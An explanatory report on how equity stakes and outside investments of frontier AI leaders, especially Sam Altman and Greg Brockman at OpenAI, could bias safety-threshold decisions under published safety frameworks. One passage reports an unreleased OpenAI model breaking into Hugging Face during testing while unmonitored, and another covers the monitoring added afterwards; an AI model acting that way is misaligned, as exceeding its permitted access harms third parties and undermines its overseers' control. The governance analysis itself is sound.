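# Equity stakes of frontier AI chief executives and their bearing on safety decisions

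## What does it mean to own part of an AI company, and why does it bear on safety?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (now part of SpaceX) are among the companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. Their leaders decide, or help decide, whether a new model is safe enough to train further or release. Several of them also hold an equity stake in their company, a share of its ownership usually given as a percentage. The stake gains value as the company does, and caution can slow the company down. The person who judges whether a model is dangerous may therefore also be the person with the most money to lose by acting on that danger.

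This is a conflict of interest, a situation in which a decision-maker's private gain could run counter to their duty in making the decision. Having a conflict of interest is not in itself wrongdoing. A judge who owns shares in a company on trial has one even if the ruling is fair.

### Shares, options and awards

A company divides its ownership into shares. Someone who has 20 million of a company's 1 billion shares owns 2% of it and, roughly speaking, has a claim on 2% of what its owners would receive in a sale. A company's valuation is the total value put on it. For a company on a stock exchange, that is the share price times the number of shares. A private company has no daily share price, so people usually multiply the number of shares by the price investors paid per share in the latest funding round. That price may be many months old, and the owner often has no easy way to sell at it.

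Founders usually get their shares at the start, when the shares are worth almost nothing. People who join later mostly receive promises of shares, which come in a few forms. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $100 and the share rises to $180, the option is worth $80 to someone who uses it now. If the share falls to $60, the holder doesn't use it. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share at a later date, free of charge, so it keeps some value even after a fall. Both normally vest, meaning they become the holder's property in steps, often over about four years, and someone who leaves early gives up the rest. A performance award gives the executive shares only if the company meets set targets, and a target can be a valuation.

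These forms give their holders different reasons to care about risk. A shareholder gains when the share price rises and loses when it falls. An option holder gains fully from a rise above the fixed price, but loses nothing more from a further fall once the price is below it. A salary hardly changes with the share price.

### What a funding round does to a stake

A hypothetical company is worth $100 billion, with 1 billion shares at $100 each. Its chief executive owns 2%. A new funding round doubles the valuation, and the company issues 10% more shares to the round's investors.

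| | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Shares in existence | 1,000 million | 1,100 million |
| Price per share | $100 | $181.82 |
| Leader's shares | 20 million | 20 million |
| Leader's percentage | 2% | 1.82% |
| Leader's wealth in shares | $2 billion | $3.64 billion |

The leader has sold nothing and bought nothing. The percentage fell because the total number of shares grew, an effect known as dilution, while the wealth rose by 82%. A report that a founder's stake has shrunk is therefore quite compatible with the founder having become much richer. (The table counts the investors' new money, about $18 billion, as part of the $200 billion. If the $200 billion were the value before that money came in, the price would be $200 a share and the leader would have $4 billion. News reports often leave out which of the two they mean.)

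The percentage also depends on which shares one counts. Suppose the company has promised its staff another 100 million shares through options and awards. The fully diluted count includes all promised shares, which brings the total to 1,200 million and the leader's stake to 1.67%. The US securities regulator uses a different count, beneficial ownership, which covers the shares that a person owns, controls or can acquire within 60 days. A prospectus, the document that a company files with the regulator before it sells shares to the public, reports beneficial ownership.

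### Value and votes

Shares usually carry votes as well. Shareholders elect the board of directors, and the board hires and dismisses the chief executive. In the simplest case each share has one vote, but some companies, including Meta, have a second class of shares with ten votes each, held mostly by the founder. If the invented leader's 20 million shares had ten votes each and all other shares had one, they would have carried about 17% of the votes before the funding round while making up 2% of the company's value. On the same terms, a founder with a little over 9% of all shares could outvote all the other shareholders combined.

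A share of the company's value gives a leader something to lose from a safety delay. Voting control, the power to decide shareholder votes, determines whether anyone can remove a leader who judges badly. A leader needs neither to make safety decisions, since that authority normally comes with the job.

### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one, including all six named above. These voluntary documents also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the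 AI governance research centre GovAI.

In the basic design, the developer names a dangerous ability in advance, tests each new model for it, and adds safeguards if the model has it. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two levels OpenAI uses. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and must have adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development.

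Applying such a policy requires a threshold judgement, which means deciding whether a model has reached a danger level in the safety framework and whether its safeguards suffice. OpenAI had to make this judgement about its model Astra in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI halts Astra projects due to risks of cyber attacks* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the company halted some internal projects in early August because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met this threshold, meaning that, given the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. As a safeguard, OpenAI decided to release Astra broadly but limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of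 testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026).

### Who makes the final decision

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, which "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject. Sam Altman heads that leadership as chief executive, and a committee of the board oversees its decisions. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was replacing the framework, having found that it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI still used it for the Astra decision two weeks later.

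Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals create much of the same risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

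Under the same policy, neither the outside reviewers of a Risk Report nor anyone above them in their organisation's chain of command may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy sets no such condition for the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer. That is understandable, because it would disqualify nearly any founder, but it means Anthropic lets shareholders make the judgement while barring them from reviewing it as outsiders.

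Google is less specific. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the body that accepts or rejects the remaining risk only as "the appropriate governance function". In an update on its responsible AI work, Google (2026) says that model releases get approval at Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, finds the governance section thin and the whole framework dependent on internal judgement.

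Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* set out a central review that involved "senior decision-makers" from planning to release. In April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with a version it called more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, as chief executive and holder of most of Meta's votes, can overrule any of those decision-makers. xAI also has a policy, its Risk Management Framework. SpaceX owns xAI, so xAI's management answers to Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive.

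### Where the judgement leaves room for bias

Ownership matters to safety decisions because tests cannot simply show whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, explains that its routine tests measure proxies for danger. A low score can help rule out a danger, but a high score does not prove that the model has crossed the danger threshold. Each round of testing gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. The final finding is a "holistic judgment". Google also acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

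Even a numerical threshold can leave a lot to judgment. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company would count it as reached if progress ran at twice the normal rate and automated research plausibly explained much of the doubling. Suppose the normal rate is a ninefold gain in a year, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency. Twice that rate would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain. But somebody still has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and decide how much of the difference to attribute to automation rather than to more staff or chips.

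OpenAI narrows the gap by treating models as past the threshold when it cannot rule out that they are, as it did with Astra in August. This only helps if someone suspects the danger, though. Earlier in the summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account in Constantin's report. Nothing suggests that money caused the mistake, but outsiders would struggle to tell an honest underestimate from one influenced by financial interest, and people inside the company quite possibly would too.

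The safeguards raise a similar difficulty. OpenAI's standard is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google's is that the remaining risk is "acceptable", with safeguards in proportion, "balancing safety with innovation". Under both standards, someone has to decide what counts as enough. Google also allows its reviewers to consider what competitors have released, on the reasoning that one more model adds little risk if a rival's is equally capable and has weaker protections. That may well be true, but a company in a crowded market can nearly always make this argument, which is presumably why Anthropic asks for extra approval when it relies on it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI sets itself the goal of making a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before any major training run continues, and admits that it will be hard to make these arguments as rigorous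 as the ones for aviation or nuclear power.

Safety measures can also slow a company down and limit what its customers can do. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the break-in uses about 20% extra computing power, Constantin reported, and the company also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. Astra's safeguards may interrupt customers' harmless work, and they keep some defenders from using the model to find weaknesses in their own systems, as Fried noted. Some of these drawbacks affect the public, so even someone with no financial stake would weigh them. A shareholder would also have to consider their own possible losses. If a delay took 5% off the invented company's $200 billion valuation, its leader would lose about $182 million, while a safety officer on a fixed salary would lose nothing.

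Shares also give their owner a reason to be careful, because a disaster can ruin a company. But this incentive is weaker than it looks when the harm falls on outsiders. OpenAI counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the invented company had to pay the full $1 billion, the leader would bear about $18 million of it, a tenth of the loss from the delay. Lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers could make the true cost far higher, but shareholders as such cannot lose more than their shares are worth.

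Showing that AI leaders have an incentive does not show that they have acted on it. The first claim to establish is that they hold large stakes, which company filings, court records and estimates can confirm or refute for each person. The second is that a stake can bias a judgement about danger. The evidence for this comes mostly from psychology experiments and from executives in other industries, and the claim could be true even if no AI leader had ever been swayed. The third, that stakes have biased decisions about AI, is much harder to establish. A decision to release a model is weak evidence of bias, because someone with no shares might have made the same one. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra is weak evidence against bias, because although the company made a real sacrifice, nobody can observe how long leaders with no stake would have waited.

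## Does Sam Altman own any of OpenAI?

Sam Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly. He has a small indirect interest through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. OpenAI's board has discussed giving him shares of his own at least once. It is very unusual for a founder who runs a company worth more than $1 trillion to own so little of it, and the reasons date from OpenAI's first years.

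### A non-profit with nothing to own

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) recounts. A non-profit has no shareholders, so none of the founders had a stake in it. Altman later testified that he gave it $3.75 million at the start and then gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). (These were presumably interests in other companies, since OpenAI had no shares to hand out.)

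In 2017 the founders decided they needed far more money for computing power and discussed setting up a for-profit company. Altman told the court that Elon Musk, a co-founder and then the largest donor, wanted most of the equity and control of the company (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman also said he was frustrated that Musk's proposed split did not reflect the other founders' work. The talks failed, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

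In March 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Investors and employees could hold something close to ordinary startup equity, but with a cap on returns. The earliest investors could earn at most 100 times their money. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit.

The 2019 rules are also why Altman took no stake. He was a director of the non-profit as well as chief executive, and only a minority of directors could hold a stake at once. Those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI therefore began with the view that people with equity should not settle conflicts between profit and mission.

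### What Altman told the Senate

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified about AI regulation before a Senate subcommittee. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Chris Coons asked how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Altman replied that a model has to "meet a bar of safety", and that OpenAI had spent well over six months on GPT-4 after training it, partly on "deciding also what the standards were going to be". By this account, OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether its model met it.

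When Senator John Kennedy questioned him next, Altman said, "I have no equity in OpenAI," and added that he was paid enough for health insurance. The answer made him a more persuasive witness, because he was asking Congress to license companies like his own and seemed to have no financial stake in the outcome.

Altman's 2023 answer to the senators was true of shares in his own name, but it left out his indirect interest through Y Combinator. OpenAI disclosed that interest the same year on its web page about its corporate structure, which stated that Altman's only interest was through a Y Combinator fund that made a small investment before he joined full-time. Three years later, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo confronted Altman with the omission, and Altman confirmed the indirect interest. iwirednews' *Memes on his phone! Sam Altmans trial testimony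 takes a turn* (2026) goes too far in presenting this as the first time he had ever admitted it.

Altman has not said how large this interest is. Even a very small percentage could be worth a lot of money, since 0.01% of a company worth $1.25 trillion is $125 million. That would still be a small part of Altman's fortune, which Forbes put at about $3.5 billion in *Republicans Investigate Sam Altman's Personal Investments For Conflicts Of Interest* (2026). Forbes attributed the entire fortune to his stakes in other companies.

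### The reports of a 7% grant

In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was discussing giving Altman a 7% stake as part of a plan to remove the company from the non-profit's control. Investors were negotiating a funding round at the time at a valuation of about $150 billion, which would have made the stake worth about $10.5 billion.

Altman told staff the next day that talk of a "giant equity stake" was untrue, according to CNBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, told CNBC that the board had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would help the company and its mission, but had not discussed specific figures or made a decision. CNBC also reported that investors had raised concerns about Altman's lack of a stake.

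The 7% figure comes from anonymous sources, and Taylor, the board's chair, denied that the board had discussed any number. But he confirmed that it had discussed giving Altman equity. Altman denied the size of the stake and the existence of a plan. Neither man ruled out a later grant.

The wider plan then met opposition, and in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that this left Altman only partway to his goal of separating the company from the non-profit. The division of ownership also remained open, and Fortune (2025) reported that Taylor would not say how large a share the non-profit would get.

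### Who received what in 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI finished replacing its capped-profit arrangement with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. In this recapitalisation, the people and organisations with claims on the old company received shares in the new one that have no cap on returns.

The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, then worth about $130 billion, according to Quartz (2026). That implies the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft held 27%, worth about $135 billion according to *Sam Altman's OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation* (Richmond, 2026). The remaining 47% belonged to other investors and to current and former employees.

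Altman was not among the new shareholders after the recapitalisation, which would have been an obvious moment to grant him equity. He has continued to say that he has no direct stake, most recently in October 2026.

It did give the foundation a very large financial interest of its own. At the end of 2025 the foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025. It is meant to hold OpenAI to its mission, but it loses money on paper whenever the company loses value. Its directors cannot keep the gains for themselves, an important difference from owning shares. But they may well want a richer charity, and they could sincerely believe that the money will do good.

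Altman made a version of this argument at the trial. He told the jury that he was enthusiastic about the company's growth because it had made the foundation one of the world's wealthiest charities, and that he did not believe he could have raised $200 billion for a non-profit through philanthropy.

### What the trial disclosed about other leaders

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. On 4 May 2026, Brockman testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money in OpenAI, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). The figure was not previously public. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time, so Brockman owned roughly 3.5% of it.

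Brockman also has financial ties to Altman. In 2017 Altman gave him a percentage of the Altman family office, the firm that manages Altman's private wealth. That share was worth $10 million at the time, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, warned Musk in an email that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. When Musk's lawyer asked Brockman about his loyalty to Altman, Brockman replied that he wasn't sure he would put it that way.

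Brockman also had to explain his outside holdings. He owned shares in the chip startup Cerebras while OpenAI was discussing buying it, and OpenAI has since committed to large purchases of Cerebras chips. He also has a stake in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that Altman has backed.

Under the 2025 safety framework, Altman had the last word on whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, but he does not judge risks alone. He works every day with his deputy, Brockman, who has tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI shares, and with staff who also hold equity. If wealth biases judgement, it could affect Altman's decisions through their advice. Brockman's share of the family office also gives him a financial reason to stay on good terms with Altman, which may make him less willing to disagree with Altman when he should.

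The trial did not settle whether either man had put personal gain ahead of the mission, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case.

### The prospectus and the regret

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator, which can review it before the public can read it. OpenAI has since postponed the listing, so there is still no public table of who owns the company.

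Once OpenAI publishes the prospectus, it will have to list what its directors and top executives own, which should show whether Altman has any shares, options or awards that count as beneficial ownership. The list may not include any stake he holds through Y Combinator, because beneficial ownership depends largely on who can vote or sell the shares, and a passive investor in a fund usually can do neither.

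In an interview that *Vanity Fair* published on 5 October 2026, Altman confirmed that he has no direct equity in OpenAI and described "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through Y Combinator (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He said he wished he had taken the stock. He called his decision not to take it a mistake, because most people do not think about the world that way, and said that having no equity had become a "big trust-destroying thing".

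In the same interview, Altman promised that OpenAI would put its mission first after a listing, even if the share price fell a lot. He owns almost no shares, so a fall would cost him much less than it would cost Brockman. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, Altman said that "would be closer to true" and called it the most interesting and impactful job in the world.

His regret is not a request for shares, and there have been no public reports since then of a new proposal to grant him any, though private discussions could have taken place.

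### What 7% would be worth now

OpenAI's valuation has risen more than eightfold since the reports of 2024, and the value of a hypothetical 7% stake has risen with it.

| Date | Valuation | Value of 7% |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 (under discussion) | about $150 billion | $10.5 billion |
| October 2025 | about $500 billion | $35 billion |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | $59.6 billion |
| November 2026 (round still open) | $1,250 billion | $87.5 billion |

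The last price, a $1.25 trillion valuation, comes from a funding round that OpenAI has not finished. Investors had paid in $11 billion by 6 November and might add up to $9 billion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, confirmed that the new valuation was almost one and a half times the March figure, according to *OpenAI's Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (EconoTimes, 2026). By 2 December OpenAI had extended the round, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. If the $1.25 trillion excludes the new money and OpenAI raises the full $20 billion, the company would be worth $1.27 trillion afterwards and the 7% stake $88.9 billion.

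The figure also depends on what "7%" means. In the table, it means that Altman would own 7% of the company after the grant. If OpenAI instead issued him new shares equal to 7% of its existing shares, he would own 7 out of every 107 shares, or 6.5%, worth about $82 billion. A stake granted in 2024 would also have shrunk as a percentage since then. The March 2026 round alone, which raised $122 billion at an $852 billion valuation, would have cut 7% to 6%.

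A grant of new shares to Altman would dilute every other owner's stake. If he ended up with 7% of the company, each of those stakes would lose 7% of its value. The foundation's stake was worth about $200 billion in May, so it would have lost about $14 billion. A board with a duty to the charity would need a very good reason to agree to this, so a grant as large as 7% may be harder to get now than it would have been in 2024.

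At the November price, Brockman's stake would be worth about $44 billion if he has sold nothing. Half of a 7% grant would give Altman a stake worth about the same.

### Does having no shares make him a better judge?

The case for saying yes is that if Altman delays a model and OpenAI loses value, he loses almost nothing through share ownership, while Brockman could lose billions. Other chief executives also want power, status and a place in history, but most of them own shares as well. Taking the shares away removes the motive that is easiest to measure, even if it leaves the others in place.

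Critics doubt that the motive has gone. They point first to Altman's other investments, some of which are in companies that do business with OpenAI. In May 2026, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report that Altman's limited disclosures had made it "impossible to understand" how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. The chairman asked for the company's conflict-of-interest policies and for details of the audit committee that is supposed to review such cases. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had recused himself where appropriate. If he held an ordinary stake in OpenAI, outsiders would at least know what it gave him an incentive to do and roughly how strong that incentive was.

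A future grant is a separate worry because someone who might receive shares later already has some reason to care about the company's value. If Altman had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of one day receiving 7% of OpenAI, that chance would have an expected value of $4.4 billion at the current valuation, more than the $3.5 billion that Forbes estimated for everything he owns. A board could weaken the link to the company's growth by fixing the grant in dollars instead of as a percentage. The board would also decide whether he had earned the grant, so if the directors cared most about safety, the prospect of receiving it could even make him more careful. Altman could largely remove this worry by permanently and publicly giving up any future equity, but his comments in October suggest that he would rather have had the shares.

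Boards often hold executives accountable by paying them in shares, so that they lose money when they damage the company. Altman's lack of shares presumably bothered OpenAI's investors in 2024 partly for this reason. Without them, the board's main hold over him is the power to dismiss him. It did so in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after employees protested. He testified that one of his conditions for returning was a new board that "would work with me". He now heads both the company and the foundation that oversees it. When Molo asked whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line, Altman eventually answered, "I have no present intent of doing so."

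But a stock grant would fix little of this. If Altman held shares, he would lose money when OpenAI's value fell, whether the cause was a mistake or a safety delay. Shares would not make him easier to dismiss, and voting shares could make it harder. The accountability argument is a good reason to make the board more independent, but a much weaker reason to give Altman $87.5 billion in stock.

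## How else does Altman gain when OpenAI grows?

Altman's fortune is in startups, and several of them do business with OpenAI. When OpenAI signs a contract with a company he partly owns, that company can expect more revenue and can raise money more easily, so his shares become more valuable. This is true whether the company sells to OpenAI, buys from it or does research with it. If OpenAI buys the whole company, he gets paid for his shares.

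Altman owns stakes in hundreds of startups and built much of this portfolio while he ran Y Combinator, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line* (Jin and Clark, 2026). Boards of public companies typically bar top executives from taking large stakes in outside ventures, the article notes, but OpenAI's board let Altman keep his.

During the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had invested. His stakes in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). These are the five whose values Reuters reported:

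| Company | Business with OpenAI | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | Agreements on future electricity, 2024 and March 2026 | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe (payments) | Handles payments for ChatGPT | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | Joint research on an AI model for designing proteins | $258 million |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | Computing contract, announced January 2026 | $3.2 million |
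| Reddit (online forums) | Content deal, May 2024 | Already sold; worth over $600 million in March 2024 |

The other four were Lattice, which makes staff-management software; Formation Bio, which develops drugs; Humane, whose wearable device ran on OpenAI's models; and Software Applications, which OpenAI bought in October 2025.

### Helion, from first investment to new valuation

Helion makes up about two thirds of the total in the table. It is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant and has no revenue yet. Altman first invested in 2015 and became chairman that year. In 2021 he put in $375 million of a $500 million funding round, and by late 2025 he owned roughly a third of the company, according to GeekWire.

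In late 2022, Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies signed an agreement in 2024 that gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy power later. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it.

In January 2025, Helion raised money at a valuation of $5.4 billion. Altman took part and asked the Japanese investor SoftBank to join while it was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Jin and Clark reported, citing a person familiar with the discussions.

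Helion later ran short of cash, and Altman asked OpenAI to lead its next funding round. The plan was for OpenAI to invest about $500 million at a valuation of about $35 billion, according to *Journal* reporting that the House Oversight Committee quoted in its letter to Altman. OpenAI would have received about 1.4% of Helion, and the paper value of Altman's stake would have risen from about $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion. Some employees stayed out of the internal chat channel about the investment because they worried their comments might end up in court.

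OpenAI refused to invest in Helion but took rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of its electricity by 2035, according to a summary of the *Journal*'s account in Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026). Axios's *Scoop* (2026) had reported in March that the talks also covered 5 gigawatts by 2030, a hundred times the 50 megawatts in Helion's contract with Microsoft. Altman left Helion's board that month and, according to Axios's source, took no part in the negotiations.

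Shopifreaks adds that Helion used the agreement to attract other investors. In June 2026, Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Helion, 2026). Thrive Capital, also a major investor in OpenAI, led the round. If Altman had kept all his shares and Helion had issued no others in between, his stake was now worth about $4.6 billion, a gain of about $2.9 billion. OpenAI had not announced any electricity purchases by then, and Altman had testified a few weeks earlier that it had never made any.

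Nobody can say how much of the gain came from OpenAI's agreement. Helion had also reached record temperatures in its test machine, and Mathur (2026), in *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*, linked the investment to AI data centres' surging demand for electricity. But the outside investors paid less than half what OpenAI would have paid under Altman's proposal, which suggests that OpenAI was right to turn it down. Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*, reported that by September it was also uncertain whether Helion could start supplying Microsoft in 2028 as promised.

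When Molo asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That leaves out the earlier choice of which suppliers the board should consider. Altman had recommended Helion to the board. He also said that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes into securing energy and computing power, and until March he did that work while chairing an energy company. His influence has limits, though, since OpenAI rejected the investment he wanted.

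### Cerebras and the price of its shares

Cerebras makes unusually large chips that run AI models quickly. Altman first invested in the company in 2017 and held 89,373 shares at the end of 2025, according to Fahrutdinov's *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO*.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would use 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing power. The deal is worth more than $20 billion, according to Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), or about forty times Cerebras' 2025 revenue. Cerebras then raised money at a much higher price, based on share prices in The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*, and went public in May.

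| Date | Price per share | Altman's 89,373 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about $36 | $3.2 million |
| February 2026, private funding round | $89 | $8.0 million |
| 14 May 2026, offering price | $185 | $16.5 million |
| 14 May 2026, first trade | $350 | $31.3 million |

A contract that large probably explains a good part of the rise, although Cerebras had also signed up Amazon. Yet the deal is a weak example of self-dealing, because OpenAI gained far more than Altman did. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion and received warrants (similar to stock options) for over 33 million shares, according to AIChief's *OpenAI's cozy partner Cerebras is on track for a blockbuster IPO*. That is about 370 times as many shares as Altman owns. Weinberg estimated in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* that OpenAI's windfall could eventually top $5 billion. OpenAI also had an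 ordinary business reason for the deal, which was to make its models respond faster (OpenAI, 2026).

The warrants give OpenAI itself an interest in the share price of its supplier, Cerebras. About 17% of them vest only if Cerebras keeps an average valuation of $40 billion for a month, according to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026).

### Other companies and the limits of recusal

Altman's part in the Reddit deal is harder to reconcile with a full recusal. When OpenAI announced the partnership in May 2024, it disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder. It said OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. In court, Molo accused Altman of leading the negotiations. Altman replied that the deal, worth $200 million, grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the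 most about it. He said other people were in the room and the board would approve any final terms.

OpenAI's researchers helped Retro Biosciences build a model that redesigns proteins used to turn ordinary cells into stem cells. OpenAI told *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that Altman was not directly involved in the work.

A year later, OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a startup co-founded by Altman that develops links between brains and computers. OpenAI said in its announcement that he had done so in a personal capacity, but did not give the size of his stake. The investment came too late for the court's list, which stopped at the end of 2025.

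Tools for Humanity, which Altman also co-founded, scans people's eyes to verify that they are human. It could become useful to OpenAI as AI-written accounts spread online, but it was not on the list of companies that had done business with OpenAI. Oklo, a nuclear startup that Altman used to chair, was not on the list either. He left its board in 2025 so that Oklo could explore deals with AI companies, co-founder Caroline Cochran told CNBC, according to NeuronFeed. He gave the same reason for leaving Helion's board a year later. Leaving a board ends his formal duty to the company, but he keeps his shares and so his financial interest. As part of a project to put data centres in space, he also sought OpenAI's backing for Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his family office has invested.

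### The fund in Altman's name

The OpenAI Startup Fund raised a different problem. Altman controlled it, although OpenAI said he had no money in it. OpenAI launched the fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, using money from Microsoft and other outside partners. Axios reported in February 2024 that Altman legally owned it. OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name because that was the quickest way to get started, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary.

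The legal owner of a venture fund usually receives a share of its profits, often about 20%. OpenAI said that Altman had no financial interest in the OpenAI Startup Fund. But he was still its legal owner when the board dismissed him in November 2023, and OpenAI could have faced a dispute over the fund if he had not returned. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, later said that he had never told the board he owned it. In March 2024, OpenAI transferred control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund, according to a securities filing.

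The fund is therefore poor evidence that Altman enriched himself, but better evidence that OpenAI's directors did not always know what he controlled. Directors need to know about a chief executive's interests in order to manage them.

### What officials asked, and how OpenAI replied

The House committee is investigating whether companies use money from non-profits to inflate the value of startups in which their executives hold stakes. Its letter gave OpenAI until 22 May to hand over documents going back to 2015. Ten Republican state attorneys general also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), accusing Altman of "a history of self-dealing", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They feared that state pension funds would become "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares after a listing, because those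 funds invest in broad baskets of stocks, as Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reported. The SEC declined to comment. Both letters make allegations and ask for information, but neither is a finding against Altman.

Altman's defence in court was that he had followed "standard corporate recusal". OpenAI's board strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy when it set up the audit committee after his return. It never published the details, so outsiders cannot check whether the policy works.

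A public prospectus would make some of these conflicts easier to see. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected OpenAI's confidential filing in June to bring closer scrutiny of such deals. US rules require a company to describe transactions above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, but generally not if the executive's only interest is a stake of less than 10% in the other company. The prospectus would very likely have to describe OpenAI's dealings with Helion, but it might not list the Cerebras contract as a conflict of Altman's.

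### Faster growth or favoured suppliers?

Some of Altman's stakes would gain value as AI grows, even if OpenAI bought nothing from the companies. Helion and Oklo hope to sell electricity, and data centres need more of it as AI companies train and run larger models. A long industry-wide pause or a legal cap on computing power could reduce the value of both companies. Stripe and Retro depend much less on the size of AI models, so whether OpenAI picks them over a competitor matters more for them.

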